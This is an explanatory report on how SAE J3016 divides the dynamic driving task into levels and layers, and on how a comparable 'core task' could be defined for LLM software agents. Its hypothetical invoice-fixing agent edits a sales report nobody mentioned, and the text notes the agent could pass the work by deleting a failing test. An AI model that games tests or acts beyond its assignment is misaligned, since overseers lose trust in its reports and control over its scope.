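# How J3016 divides the driving task, and how to find the equivalent for software agents

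## What the driving standard classifies and what a software agent does

SAE J3016 defines the levels of driving automation, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle industries, first issued it in January 2014 and has revised it several times since. It mainly serves as a shared vocabulary. People apply words such as "self-driving" to very different products, and the levels let engineers, lawmakers and journalists state which parts of the driving a machine performs and which a person performs.

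Such a statement only works if everyone agrees on what counts as driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) therefore defines the dynamic driving task (DDT) as all the real-time functions required to operate a vehicle in traffic, from steering and braking to watching the road and planning manoeuvres. The DDT excludes the choice of destination, route and departure time. Each level of automation is a way of dividing up this task.

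A software agent is a program in which a language model takes many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. People who design, buy or assess agents also need to say how much of a job an agent automates. To do that, they first have to say what the job consists of, and there is no settled answer for agents.

### The edition in force

The current edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, is dated 20 September 2026. SAE still bases the levels on the roles that the human user, the automation system and the rest of the vehicle have in the dynamic driving task (DDT). Its new short descriptors replace grades of automation (partial, conditional, high) with what the person behind the wheel still has to do. Level 2, formerly "Partial Driving Automation", is now "Driver support for steering AND speed, with continual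 driver supervision necessary", plus driver intervention when needed. SAE cautions that these descriptors are not the definitions of the levels.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote the 2021 text jointly with SAE and publishes a technically equivalent version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). In July 2026 that version was still the current ISO edition, though ISO had marked it for revision. The details here follow the April 2021 text, so anyone drafting a contract or a regulation should check the exact wording against the 2026 edition.

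### Six levels, and what happens when the system fails

To place a feature, SAE International looks at five things:

- whether the feature either steers or controls speed;
- whether it does both at once;
- whether it also performs object and event detection and response (OEDR), the part of the DDT that notices, recognises and classifies what happens on the road and carries out a fitting response;
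- whether it copes with its own failures;
- whether it works only under certain conditions.

The levels below use their 2021 names. Most of the everyday examples come from SAE International's summary chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

- **Level 0, no driving automation:** the driver performs the entire DDT, even in a car with blind spot warnings or automatic emergency braking.
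- **Level 1, driver assistance:** the feature either steers or controls speed, as adaptive cruise control does, and the driver does everything else.
- **Level 2, partial driving automation:** the feature steers and controls speed at the same time, while the driver watches the road and corrects the feature when it goes wrong.
- **Level 3, conditional driving automation:** the system performs the entire DDT under certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and a person stays ready to take over on request.
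- **Level 4, high driving automation:** the system performs the entire DDT under certain conditions and also handles its own failures, so that the people in a local driverless taxi are only passengers.
- **Level 5, full driving automation:** the system does what a Level 4 system does, wherever and whenever a typically skilled human driver could reasonably drive.

The biggest change for the person in the car is between Levels 2 and 3. In the chart, SAE International tells users of the lower levels that they are driving even with their feet off the pedals, and users of the upper levels that they are not driving even in the driver's seat. In the 2021 text, the verb "supervise" is used only for Levels 1 and 2, where it means monitoring the feature, responding to its mistakes and completing the rest of the DDT. Nobody supervises a Level 3 system in this sense. Its user only has to be receptive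 to an alert, just as a person can notice a ringing telephone without watching it.

J3016 defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed a feature, such as particular roads, speeds, weather or times of day. Fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves its ODD. A person performs it at Levels 1 to 3, and the system does at Levels 4 and 5. A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

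Two of SAE International's examples show how these fit together. In the first, a Level 3 traffic jam feature meets a crash scene it cannot handle and issues a request to intervene. It is designed to keep driving for at least several seconds while the user gets ready. The user then steers around the crash and continues without needing to stop. In the second, a Level 4 vehicle in a city centre suffers a system failure. It switches on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help, all without a human driver. SAE treats performing the DDT and performing the fallback as distinct functions because a system may be capable of only the first. The main difference between Level 3 and Level 4 is that a Level 4 system can also perform the fallback.

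### What a level number means

J3016 assigns levels to features, not vehicles. The same car may offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. The level that applies at any moment depends on which feature is engaged.

SAE also restricts the levels to features that perform some of the DDT on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it acts only momentarily and does not change the driver's role. Conventional cruise control does not count either, because it holds a speed without responding to anything outside the car.

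SAE International treats the levels as categories. They do not rank systems by merit or sophistication, and there are no fractional levels such as 2.5. How hard a system is to build also depends on its operational design domain (ODD). Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been running at Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep nearly everything unexpected out of their path. A Level 3 system for open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. A level is therefore not very informative without an ODD, and SAE pairs the two in what it calls a usage specification.

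The manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE accepts that no set of tests could conclusively verify the level. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still, by role, the person who should take over, and a prototype intended for Level 4 remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language web page on the same levels, describes the combination of level and ODD as a promise that the developer makes to the public. A level is therefore useful for establishing who was supposed to be doing what, but it is not evidence of performance. SAE imposes no requirements through J3016, and a feature can fit its level and still drive badly.

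### How an agent works

In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed how researchers define and evaluate agents and found no widely accepted definition. Companies also define them differently. OpenAI focuses on the outcome, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic focuses on the method, in which the language model directs its own process and tool use. In this report, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and can take many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. Tools are functions the model can call to get information from an outside source or change something there.

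A software agent runs in a loop. An ordinary program gives the model the current state as text: the request, a description of the available tools, and a record of earlier steps. The model then chooses a next step. If that step needs a tool, the model writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and arguments, and the program runs the tool. The program then adds the result to the record and gives the whole record back to the model. The loop repeats until the model answers without a tool call or the program reaches a limit on time or money.

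In a hypothetical but ordinary run, a developer at an online shop types one sentence to an agent: "Please fix the error that customers in Switzerland get when they export an invoice." The agent can search and edit files, run commands and propose changes.

1. It searches the code for the word "export", and the search returns three files.
2. It opens the likeliest one and finds a function that formats amounts of money but handles only euros.
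3. It runs the existing tests. They all pass, so evidently none of them covers Swiss francs.
4. It writes a new test with an amount in francs, and the test fails with the same error the customers see.
5. It edits the function. The new test passes, but an older test of the monthly sales report now fails, because the report relied on the old format.
6. It edits the report as well and runs everything again, this time without failures.
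7. It opens a pull request, which is a proposed change for a colleague to review, and writes the developer a short summary.

The summary contains no tool call, so the loop ends there. The developer made one request, and the agent chose every step after it.

### Where the task begins and ends

To give this agent a level, someone would have to decide how much of the job it performed, which depends on what they take the job to be. The agent did all of it if the job was to change the code so that the export works. But if the job was to get Swiss customers their invoices, a colleague still has to review the change, someone has to release it, and perhaps someone should write to the customers who complained. A broader definition would also include deciding to fix this bug before the forty others on the list. The agent also did work that the request didn't mention, such as the new test and the change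 to the sales report, and it is unclear whether this was part of the task or an addition to it.

The driving task has clearer boundaries than software work, partly for physical reasons. SAE International describes the dynamic driving task (DDT) as the portion of driving that involves operating a vehicle in an active lane of traffic, when the vehicle is moving or about to move. A bystander could tell roughly when that starts and stops. The task is also much the same for every driver, so two manufacturers who both claim to automate all of it are making comparable claims. Software work has no agreed boundary. One vendor can define the task as running from the first edit to the last passing test, and another from the customer's complaint to the released fix. Both can claim that their agent completes the task unaided, but a buyer learns very little by comparing the claims. Any scale of agent autonomy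 has this problem unless its designers first state what task it covers.

J3016 classifies how work is divided between a system and a person, and the first purpose SAE lists for its levels is to clarify the driver's role. A better account of a software agent's abilities would not clarify its user's role. Lassiter and Bent organise their survey around five dimensions of the system: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. These are useful for deciding what to test, but an agent could do well on all five and its user might still not know which parts of the job were left to them. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which users of agents were unsure of their own role, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over.

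SAE's 2021 text avoids the word "autonomous" altogether, partly because it obscures whether a system depends on outside help for important functions, and partly because even the most advanced driving systems follow their users' commands and do not govern themselves. Both points apply to the agent in the example, which relied on a reviewer for the last check and on a developer for its goal. A buyer told that the agent was autonomous, or ninety per cent autonomous, would not learn that it relied on either person.

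Agents lack a counterpart of the DDT. We can call it the core task, meaning the functions an agent performs while pursuing a goal that someone has set. The search, the edits and the test runs are part of the core task. The developer's decision that the invoice bug was worth fixing is outside it, much as the choice of destination is outside the DDT. The change to the sales report is harder to place, because the agent made it to finish the job, but it also altered a part of the shop's software that the developer had never mentioned.

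## How driving came to be divided into three layers

The boundary around the dynamic driving task (DDT) draws on research that began more than forty years before the first edition of J3016. Some of the early researchers wanted to improve driving lessons, others wanted better road signs, and a Dutch psychologist wanted a better theory of how drivers think. Although they weren't trying to classify machines, together they worked out how to list the functions in driving and how to sort them. Anyone defining a core task for software agents has to do both.

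### A list of everything a driver does

Around 1970, American high schools were teaching nearly two million students a year to drive. It had been hard to find out whether the lessons worked, because nobody had written an explicit description of good driving. The US government's road safety agency paid a nonprofit research organisation to produce one. In *Driver Education Task Analysis*, McKnight and Adams (1970) explain how they produced it.

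They decided against simply watching drivers. Observers would have spent most of their time recording the same few repetitive actions, and might never have seen some rare but critical ones. Drivers also make mistakes, so a record of their actions would not reliably show what the task requires. Observers also cannot see a driver noticing a hazard or deciding what to do.

McKnight and Adams started instead from the situations a driver can meet:

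1. They listed the features of the road system that call for a response, such as curves, signs, snow, other cars and the driver's own tiredness. The first list had nearly 1,300 entries. Merging equivalent ones, such as six-lane and eight-lane highways, brought it down to about 1,000.
2. For each feature, they wrote down what a driver has to do about it.
3. They combined features. A hill calls for certain actions and so does snow, but a snow-covered hill calls for others as well. A thousand features make almost half a million pairs, so they compared broad categories first and then looked at individual features within them. They went on to groups of three, and stopped when a fourth feature made the situations too specific to be useful.
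4. They grouped the resulting actions, more than 1,500 of them, into tasks such as passing and parking.
5. They described each action as a specific response to a specific cue. "Checks traffic behind", for example, became "looks in rearview mirror".

Driving instructors, police officers, licensing officials and fleet safety staff then ranked the actions by how critical they were. Each judge received three sets of 25 actions. McKnight and Adams relied on judgement because the data for measuring criticality did not exist.

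Michon and Kuiken (1992), in *Generic Intelligent Driver Support*, call McKnight and Adams's analysis of driving a landmark in traffic science and put its size at some 1,700 elementary subtasks. The analysis did not contain three layers. McKnight and Adams found no clear hierarchy in driving. Some actions form part of a larger manoeuvre, but others, such as dimming the headlights for an oncoming car, are isolated responses to isolated situations. They grouped the actions by situation to make them easy to find, not to reflect any inherent structure. When an action fitted under two headings, as dimming the headlights did under night driving and meeting an oncoming car, they chose the better one and added a cross-reference.

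The list was also much broader than the DDT. It included vehicle maintenance and legal duties such as registering the car and reporting an accident. A complete list helps prevent omissions, but it does not show which of the 1,500 actions a machine would have to perform to count as driving.

### Control, guidance and navigation

Highway engineers needed to know what information drivers use, and when they use it. Allen, Lunenfeld and Alexander took up this question in *Driver Information Needs* (1971), a paper that the Federal Highway Administration's *Task Analysis of Intersection Driving Scenarios* (2006) still lists in its bibliography. They distinguished three levels of performance. Alexander, in *Research on Environmental Factors Affecting Human Behavior*, describes the levels as three activities, each with its own sources of information:

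- **Control** is the handling of the vehicle with the steering wheel, accelerator and brake. The information comes mainly from the vehicle itself, through the feel of the pedals and the way the car responds.
- **Guidance** is keeping to a safe path. The information comes from the road and from other traffic.
- **Navigation** is planning a trip and carrying it out. The information comes from maps, directions, signs and landmarks.

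Alexander argues that the activities become more complex but less important for safety from control to navigation. Most drivers control the car almost automatically, yet a driver who fails to respond to a bend will probably leave the road, while one who misses an exit sign only gets lost or delayed.

Another of Alexander's examples complicates this ranking. A driver who expects an exit on the right and finds it on the left may cut across three lanes at the last moment. The mistake begins in navigation but endangers everyone nearby. A function's level is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an error in it can do.

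### Michon's three levels

John Michon, the Dutch psychologist, had studied road users since the early 1960s. On a web page introducing these writings, Michon, in *Traffic and Safety*, recalls wanting to describe the various aspects of the driving task in one coherent model. The version that J3016 cites is in a 1985 chapter, *A Critical View of Driver Behavior Models*. Michon divided the driver's task into three levels:

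- At the **strategic** level, the driver plans the trip as a whole, including its purpose, the route and the means of transport, and weighs the costs and risks. These decisions have a long time scale compared with the rest of driving.
- At the **tactical** level, the driver carries out manoeuvres such as turning, overtaking and avoiding obstacles. These take seconds.
- At the **operational** level, also called the control level, the driver performs automatic patterns of action, such as small steering corrections. These take milliseconds.

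Each level sets criteria for the one below. A driver who is late for an appointment accepts smaller gaps in traffic than one who is out for a Sunday drive, and the decision to enter a gap determines how hard to accelerate. The outcome of a manoeuvre can also change the plan at the level above. For example, a driver who cannot get into the exit lane in time has to find another route.

Michon wrote the chapter mainly to criticise existing models of drivers. Psychologists had spent the previous fifteen years studying how people represent problems and reason about them, and Michon thought driving researchers had hardly noticed. Engineers could predict fairly precisely how a driver keeps to a lane or follows another car under ideal conditions, but their equations left out what the driver was trying to achieve. Task lists described what drivers must do but didn't explain how they choose what to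 do next. Michon proposed modelling the driver as a large set of if-then rules, an approach borrowed from computer models of human thinking.

Michon and Kuiken recount that in 1987 Michon also proposed developing a robot driver that could pass its driving test in the year 2000. But the three levels described the structure of the driving task, whether a person or a machine performed it, rather than grades of automation.

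Michon and Kuiken's own project, an electronic co-driver funded by the European Communities, shows how the levels moved into engineering. By 1992 they could call the division conventional. They gave the co-driver a navigation system for the top level, collision avoidance for the middle one, and speed and heading control for the bottom one. They also listed nine kinds of help, from making things easier to see, through warnings and advice, to robot driving. An engineer could specify which part of driving the co-driver helped with and, separately, how much of it the co-driver took over. In general the co-driver would only inform and advise while the person drove.

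### The six subtasks in J3016

SAE International's J3016 lists six subtasks of the DDT and assigns each to a layer. The list is not exhaustive. The right-hand column gives examples.

| Subtask | Layer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Operational | Correcting a slight drift in the lane |
| Speeding up and slowing down | Operational | Easing off behind a slower car |
| Monitoring the surroundings, which includes detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response | Operational and tactical | Seeing a cyclist wobble and getting ready to brake |
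| Carrying out the response | Operational and tactical | Braking, or giving the cyclist more room |
| Planning manoeuvres | Tactical | Deciding to change lanes |
| Making the vehicle easier to notice | Tactical | Indicating or sounding the horn |

The third and fourth subtasks together make up object and event detection and response (OEDR), and both belong to the operational and tactical layers. SAE International's examples of driver effort suggest that this is because a driver has to notice some things in a split second and others more slowly. Braking to avoid a sudden obstacle is a split-second reaction and therefore operational, whereas checking the mirrors is tactical. A function can therefore belong to more than one layer, and a decomposition that allowed only one would have to split the noticing in two or leave part of it out.

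SAE International also draws the driving task as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop contains steering and speed control, the next one contains the tactical functions, and the strategic functions lie outside both. Level 1 automates part of the innermost loop and Level 2 automates all of it, both with limited OEDR. Levels 3 to 5 automate both inner loops with complete OEDR. According to the caption, the drawing is not a control diagram, so engineers can structure the software differently.

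SAE warns that the names of the layers may have different meanings in other fields. In military usage, for instance, the operational level lies between strategy and tactics.

### From one driver to several roles

In Michon's model, one person handles all three levels, planning the trip, choosing the manoeuvres and turning the wheel. J3016 uses the same divisions to separate the roles of different parties. The DDT includes tactical and operational functions but not strategic ones, because SAE International treats strategic decisions as the user's. The division between tactical and operational functions roughly separates Level 2 from Level 3.

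This new use weakens one of the original reasons for the division. Psychologists could identify the operational level partly by how little thought it takes. SAE International keeps this idea when it describes operational effort as "pre-cognitive or innate", although people have to learn to steer. A computer may calculate a steering correction and a lane change with the same hardware and the same kind of program, so its functions have to be sorted by what they contribute to the trip rather than by whether they feel automatic.

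The influence of lower layers on higher ones also becomes harder to handle when a machine drives a route that a passenger chose. A human driver who misses an exit can pick a new route, but the machine has to ask the passenger or choose a new route under authority the passenger gave it earlier. A J3016 level number does not indicate which it will do.

### One overtaking manoeuvre in three layers

Suppose a woman is driving to a railway station 20 kilometres away. The road has one lane in each direction and a speed limit of 100 kilometres per hour, and she is stuck behind a lorry doing 80.

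Her strategic decisions were which train to catch, which road to take and when to leave. The drive will take 15 minutes at the lorry's speed, but would take 12 at the speed limit. She left late, so the three minutes matter. Her plan gives her a reason to overtake but doesn't specify when.

Choosing when to overtake is tactical. If she pulls out 30 metres behind the lorry and moves back in 30 metres ahead of it, her car has to gain about 80 metres on it, counting the length of both vehicles. At 20 kilometres per hour faster than the lorry, that takes a little over 14 seconds, during which she covers 400 metres. An oncoming car at the speed limit would cover another 400 metres in the same time, so she needs at least 800 metres of clear road. In practice, she looks ahead, judges the gap by eye, checks her mirrors and indicates.

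The operational part is the steering and accelerating she does to pull out and pass the lorry, including small corrections when the air around it pushes her car.

Now suppose an oncoming car appears just as she pulls out. Noticing the car and responding to it are both part of OEDR. Her response involves two layers, because braking hard is operational, while giving up the attempt and moving back behind the lorry is tactical. If no other chance comes, she may decide to catch a later train, in which case an event on the road has changed her strategic plan.

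SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 feature that takes over part of such a manoeuvre, passing a slower vehicle on a multi-lane highway once the user activates it. SAE counts deciding whether and when to overtake as tactical effort, and the user contributes to that decision by switching the feature on. The feature performs the complete DDT only from then until the manoeuvre ends, and its level would be hard to interpret without knowing when it starts and stops.

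### Sorting a function

J3016 contains definitions and examples of the layers but no procedure for placing a new function. Three questions follow from the definitions:

- **How quickly does it have to happen?** Functions that take a fraction of a second are operational, those that take seconds are tactical, and those that can take minutes or longer are strategic.
- **Does it depend on the traffic at that moment?** A driver can settle a strategic question at home with a map, but not a tactical or operational one.
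- **Whose decision is it?** Strategic decisions belong to the person who wants the trip. Tactical and operational ones belong to whoever or whatever is operating the vehicle.

Dividing driving tasks by how quickly they happen, what they depend on, or who decides them usually gives the same layers. For example, choosing a destination is slow, does not depend on the car in front, and is up to the traveller, while correcting a drift in the lane is fast, depends on the road at that moment, and is up to whoever is steering.

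They give different answers when a driver learns, 300 metres before an exit, that an accident has blocked the road ahead. At 100 kilometres per hour, the driver has about 11 seconds to take the exit. The time scale is tactical and the decision depends entirely on traffic, but it is a choice of route. SAE International counts route choice as the user's even when navigation software partly automates it, so the detour is strategic in J3016.

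The question of whose decision it is therefore overrides the other two, which makes sense in a standard meant to clarify roles. Urgency alone does not make a decision the machine's. The sales report in the invoice example raises the same conflict. The agent found the problem while working and dealt with it at once, like a driver reacting to traffic, but how the report should look may have been someone else's decision.

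### Objections to the three levels

Some driver researchers reject models of this kind because driving happens over time, which a set of levels does not represent. A model with several levels also has to explain how control passes from one to another, for example when a driver who is chatting and steering by habit suddenly has to think about a junction. In 1985, Michon called for a model that would account for such switches as well as for the levels. The question was still open in 2008, when Schaap, van der Horst and van Arem studied it with a driving simulator in *Influence of unexpected events on driving behaviour at different hierarchical levels*. They considered the interaction between the levels necessary for any comprehensive model of driving.

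In Tanida and Pöppel's model, a driver normally acts on what they anticipate. Their expectations cover longer or shorter periods at different levels, and the levels influence each other. An unpredictable event interrupts this and forces an immediate reaction, after which the driver returns to anticipating. The model keeps the hierarchy and adds an account of how a driver leaves it and returns.

Defenders can also point to experimental psychology. *Hierarchical control and driving* (2015) presents evidence that driving, like typing or playing an instrument, depends on a hierarchy in which limited attention works together with automatic routines. This is a good reply to anyone who doubts that driving has a hierarchy, but it supports only two parts, attention and routine. The division between them corresponds best to the line around the operational level. It supports the line between tactical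 and strategic functions much less, since choosing a gap and choosing a route can both take attention.

That second line marks the edge of the DDT, and its justification has to be practical. Engineers, regulators and buyers can use it if they all place a given function on the same side, whether or not the brain has a matching boundary. Similarly, designers of a software agent can divide its work into three layers without finding three layers inside the language model, but they do have to specify what happens when an event during the work calls the original plan into question.

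## Why J3016 leaves destination, route and timing out

In section 8.10 of the 2021 text, SAE International explains that J3016 leaves out decisions about whether, when and where to go, and how to get there, because they are "user-determined aspects of the broader driving task". They remain the user's decisions even when software makes part of them, as when navigation software chooses a route.

SAE notes that in a fleet of driverless taxis or delivery vehicles, software may set the timing, plan the routes and select the destinations, "in accordance with purposes defined by the user". The user here is the dispatcher, the person or company that puts the vehicles into service. The definition of the dynamic driving task (DDT) has no exception for such fleets, so these decisions stay outside the DDT even if no person makes them individually.

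Suppose a taxi company tells its software to keep waiting times short. Just before a football match ends, the software sends an empty car to the stadium. Nobody at the company picked the stadium, the time or the road, but the trip still counts as user-determined because the company set its purpose. J3016 therefore excludes these decisions because they belong to the user, even when a machine can make them.

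However, "user-determined" can describe both a passenger who types in an address and a company that states a purpose but may never see the individual choices. SAE International does not specify how narrow that purpose has to be. "Keep waiting times short" and "Earn as much as possible with these cars" both seem to qualify, although the second leaves almost every decision to the software.

The exclusion also makes the upper levels workable. A system at Level 3 or above performs the entire DDT while it is engaged. If the DDT included choosing the destination, a taxi that went where its passenger asked would leave part of the task to the passenger, so it could not qualify for Level 3 or above even if it did all the driving.

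SAE is less consistent about routes than about destinations and timing. The definition of the DDT excludes "trip scheduling and selection of destinations and waypoints", and a footnote to the table of levels mentions only destinations and when to travel. Routes appear in sections 8.10 and 8.11, in the discussion at the end of the document. Anyone who uses the definition alone will therefore have an exclusion that doesn't mention routes.

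### Ability and authority

SAE International uses the same idea in Section 7.1.1, where it rejects the word "autonomous". Robotics researchers originally used the word for systems with both the ability and the authority to make decisions independently. The taxi software can choose a destination, but its authority to do so comes from the company. SAE argues that even the most advanced systems obey their users' commands. This argument is about authority, so it would still hold if the software planned trips better than any person.

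SAE also avoids the word "control" for similar reasons. Saying that a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that people have lost all authority over the vehicle, when they have only stopped steering it.

A system can obey its users without doing so instantly. If someone in a Level 4 car asks to take over in the middle of a tight curve, the system may hand over gradually, as the person shows through the steering wheel that they are ready. In a car with no driving controls, passengers may have an emergency lever to demand a stop, but the system determines whether the car pulls onto the shoulder or stops in its path, depending on what is available.

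### Closed roads

SAE International excludes even a last-minute detour around a blocked road from the DDT, because the user decides the route. The British standards body's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (BSI, 2023) instead excludes strategic functions because they take longer than the seconds needed for a manoeuvre. By that test, a detour chosen in seconds looks tactical and would be part of the DDT. Both bodies cite Michon's three levels, and their reasons lead to the same classification for most decisions.

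In SAE's own example of a diversion, a Level 3 feature on a motorway reaches a serious crash, where emergency crews are sending all traffic to the exit, and asks the person in the driver's seat to take over. That person then does all the driving, so SAE doesn't have to classify leaving the motorway as a tactical or a strategic decision.

According to SAE International, police who use a loudspeaker to tell traffic to disregard a stop sign do not become drivers, because they only create conditions that the system senses. If an officer waves a driverless taxi into a side street, the taxi has no one to hand over to. Following the instruction is presumably a response to an event, and so part of the DDT. Choosing how to reach the destination from the side street is route planning, so a single detour can involve both.

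### Help from a distance

SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists terms for remote support among the main changes in the 2021 edition of J3016. Remote assistance means that a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle in a situation it cannot handle. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 4 vehicle comes to unannounced roadworks and reports that it cannot get past. The remote assistant provides a new path around them, and the vehicle drives it.

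SAE International holds that the vehicle still performs the complete DDT with this help. That is slightly awkward, because finding a way around cones looks like manoeuvre planning, which is one of the six subtasks. SAE treats the path as advice, in contrast to remote driving, where a person steers or brakes in real time and can overrule the system. It does not specify how detailed the advice can become, and an assistant who drew a path every ten metres would be doing much of the tactical work without steering or braking.

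Note 2 to the definition allows an assistant to give the car "revised goals and/or tasks". Note 3 excludes instructions about which destination to choose or when to start a trip, since those belong to dispatch, even if the same employee does both jobs. Telling the car to wait behind a fire engine is assistance, while sending it to another airport terminal is dispatch. But SAE does not define "goal", so some instructions are hard to classify. If the passenger's street is closed and the employee tells the car to let them out at the next corner, this could be a revised goal or a new destination.

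### Stops, waypoints and parking spaces

SAE International excludes choosing waypoints from the DDT but does not define "waypoint". A passenger who adds a stop at a pharmacy is clearly choosing one. Engineers also use the word for the closely spaced points along a path that software plans for the next few seconds. Excluding those points would remove most manoeuvre planning from the DDT, so the exclusion must refer to places that someone wants the trip to include.

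J3016 has no specific rule for exactly where a taxi picks someone up. SAE notes that "dispatch" ordinarily means sending a vehicle to a particular pick-up or drop-off location, which suggests that the user decides the location. But a van may be parked at the address, and then something has to choose another place to stop. The closest example is a Level 4 parking feature, where the user sends the car to a designated car park and the car finds a space there.

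By analogy, the user chooses the place and the vehicle chooses where to stop within it. This works well if the taxi stops 20 metres past the door. If it stops on the far side of a six-lane road, a passenger in a wheelchair could reasonably say it went to a different destination. J3016 does not specify how far the vehicle can move the stopping point before the choice belongs to the user again.

### Dispatch

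Dispatching is the user's task, but SAE International uses the word in a special sense, to mean putting a vehicle into driverless service by engaging its automated driving system. A single dispatch can cover a whole day of trips. A dispatcher might engage a taxi's system at six in the morning and have no part in choosing its destinations.

SAE's examples also differ in who or what chooses the route, and the level number does not depend on this. For a Level 4 campus shuttle, the dispatcher sets a specific route. For a Level 4 delivery vehicle in a business district, the dispatcher specifies the roads but not necessarily the routes. A Level 5 car chooses its own route once the user enters a destination.

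J3016 is unclear about route changes during a trip. It lists route selection among what a fleet operator may do when authorising a trip, but its note on remote assistance assigns only destinations and starting times to dispatch. A remote employee who sends a taxi along a different main road for five kilometres could be doing either dispatch or remote assistance.

### The exclusion in law

The Texas *Transportation Code*, as amended in 2025, defines the DDT much as SAE does and excludes "strategic aspects, including determining destinations or waypoints". For Levels 3 to 5, the code refers to the April 2021 edition of J3016, so SAE's 2026 revision does not by itself change Texas law.

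Texas law defines a "human driver" as a person in the vehicle who controls all or part of the DDT, which does not include choosing a destination. A taxi passenger who enters an address is therefore not driving. The engaged system is the vehicle's operator under traffic law, and any citation goes to the owner or, for an authorised vehicle, to the holder of the authorisation. If choosing a destination were part of the DDT, the passenger might count as a human driver, and the taxi company might then avoid the rule that it needs state authorisation to carry passengers commercially without a human driver.

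The code's list of exclusions does not mention routes, and it includes "turning" among the tactical functions. Suppose a car's software chooses a road over a safer one, and the car crashes there while turning across fast traffic. One lawyer could call the mistake a bad turn, and another could call it a bad route, which would put it outside the task the system has to perform.

The United Nations' new rules also limit the DDT to operational and tactical functions. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN vehicle standards forum had approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, gives the regulations' definition of the DDT as "the real-time operational and tactical functions required to operate the vehicle". The definition doesn't mention strategic functions, but AUTOCRYPT's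 *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's guide to one of the regulations, interprets it as excluding destination selection and route planning.

The regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on 30 July, and the draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, manufacturers will have to show through simulations, track tests and road trials that their systems can safely perform the complete DDT. The definition of the DDT therefore affects what manufacturers have to prove.

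OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and their suppliers, asked about part of the boundary in *Clarification of "real-time" as used in definitions of tactical and operational functions* (2026). They sought confirmation that a system may combine its sensor readings with map data when it perceives and plans. A car can use a map to anticipate a bend that its cameras cannot see yet, which is part of driving, but it can also use the same map to choose between two roads, which J3016 leaves out of the driving task.

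European vocabularies, which have no legal force of their own, also repeat the division. FAME's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy, excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destinations and waypoints in nearly the same words as SAE.

### Does route choice belong to driving after all?

The main objection to the exclusion is that a route can be dangerous however well the car drives. One road to a hospital may require a turn across fast oncoming traffic, while another has traffic lights at every junction. If the passenger only enters the name of the hospital, software chooses the road, and software from the same company may then make the turn. It seems artificial to say that the passenger chose the road. An investigator who examined only the DDT would study the turn and might miss the choice of road that made it necessary.

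The operational design domain (ODD) is part of the answer, because it can include limits on routes. SAE International gives the example of a driverless lorry that carries parts from a port to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Its ODD includes only the port and the roads on one prescribed route, in daytime. Features at Levels 3 and 4 have to enforce such limits themselves, so a user cannot send the lorry down a road it was not designed for. These limits rule out unsuitable roads but do not rank the suitable ones, and the hospital taxi may be designed for both of its roads. They also don't help at Level 5, where there is no ODD to enforce.

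SAE uses the DDT to classify roles and imposes no safety requirements with it. A regulator can require safe route planning without calling it part of the DDT, just as it can require good tyres. If the DDT included route choice, the campus shuttle would no longer perform the entire task, because its dispatcher sets the route, and it would lose its Level 4 classification even though it drove exactly as before.

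This is a convincing defence of the definition, but it does not justify limiting a safety assessment to the DDT. When the same software plans the route and drives it, an assessor should examine both.

### Questions to ask about an agent

The same boundary cases can arise for a software agent, such as the one that fixed the Swiss invoice error:

- Who set the purpose, and how much did it settle? "Fix the Swiss invoice error" names the job. "Reduce customer complaints" would let the agent choose among all forty bugs on the list.
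- Which decisions still belong to a person when the agent works out the answer? The agent might rank the forty bugs by urgency, but someone at the shop may still be entitled to choose.
- Is a message during the work advice or a new assignment? Telling the agent which file formats the amounts is like giving a car a path around roadworks. Telling it to leave the invoices and redesign the sales report is more like dispatch.
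- How far can the agent adjust the end point? It may have to decide whether to support only francs or every currency, much as a taxi has to find a place to stop.
- Which ways of reaching the goal are off limits, and what enforces the limit? The agent could perhaps make the export work by deleting the older test that failed.
- Who answers for the means the agent chose, such as the change to the sales report?

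## Listing what an agent does with hierarchical task analysis

Deciding which parts of a job belong to a software agent first requires a list of the parts. It helps to finish the list before classifying anything, because people who start with categories tend to miss whatever doesn't fit them. McKnight and Adams could start their list of driving actions from the features of the road system. An agent's work has no road system to start from, but it does have a goal. Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) breaks a goal into subgoals, and those into smaller ones, until further detail would not be useful.

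### Goals, operations and plans

The British psychologists John Annett and K. D. Duncan published HTA in 1967 as a way to work out what people in steelworks and petrochemical plants needed to learn. Annett (2003), in *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, explains that the older time-and-motion studies could describe repetitive physical work, but automation had reduced that work and added the mental effort of monitoring complex machinery. The method later spread beyond training. Stanton (2006), in *Hierarchical task analysis*, lists uses including interface design, error prediction, workload assessment and function allocation (deciding what people do and what machines do).

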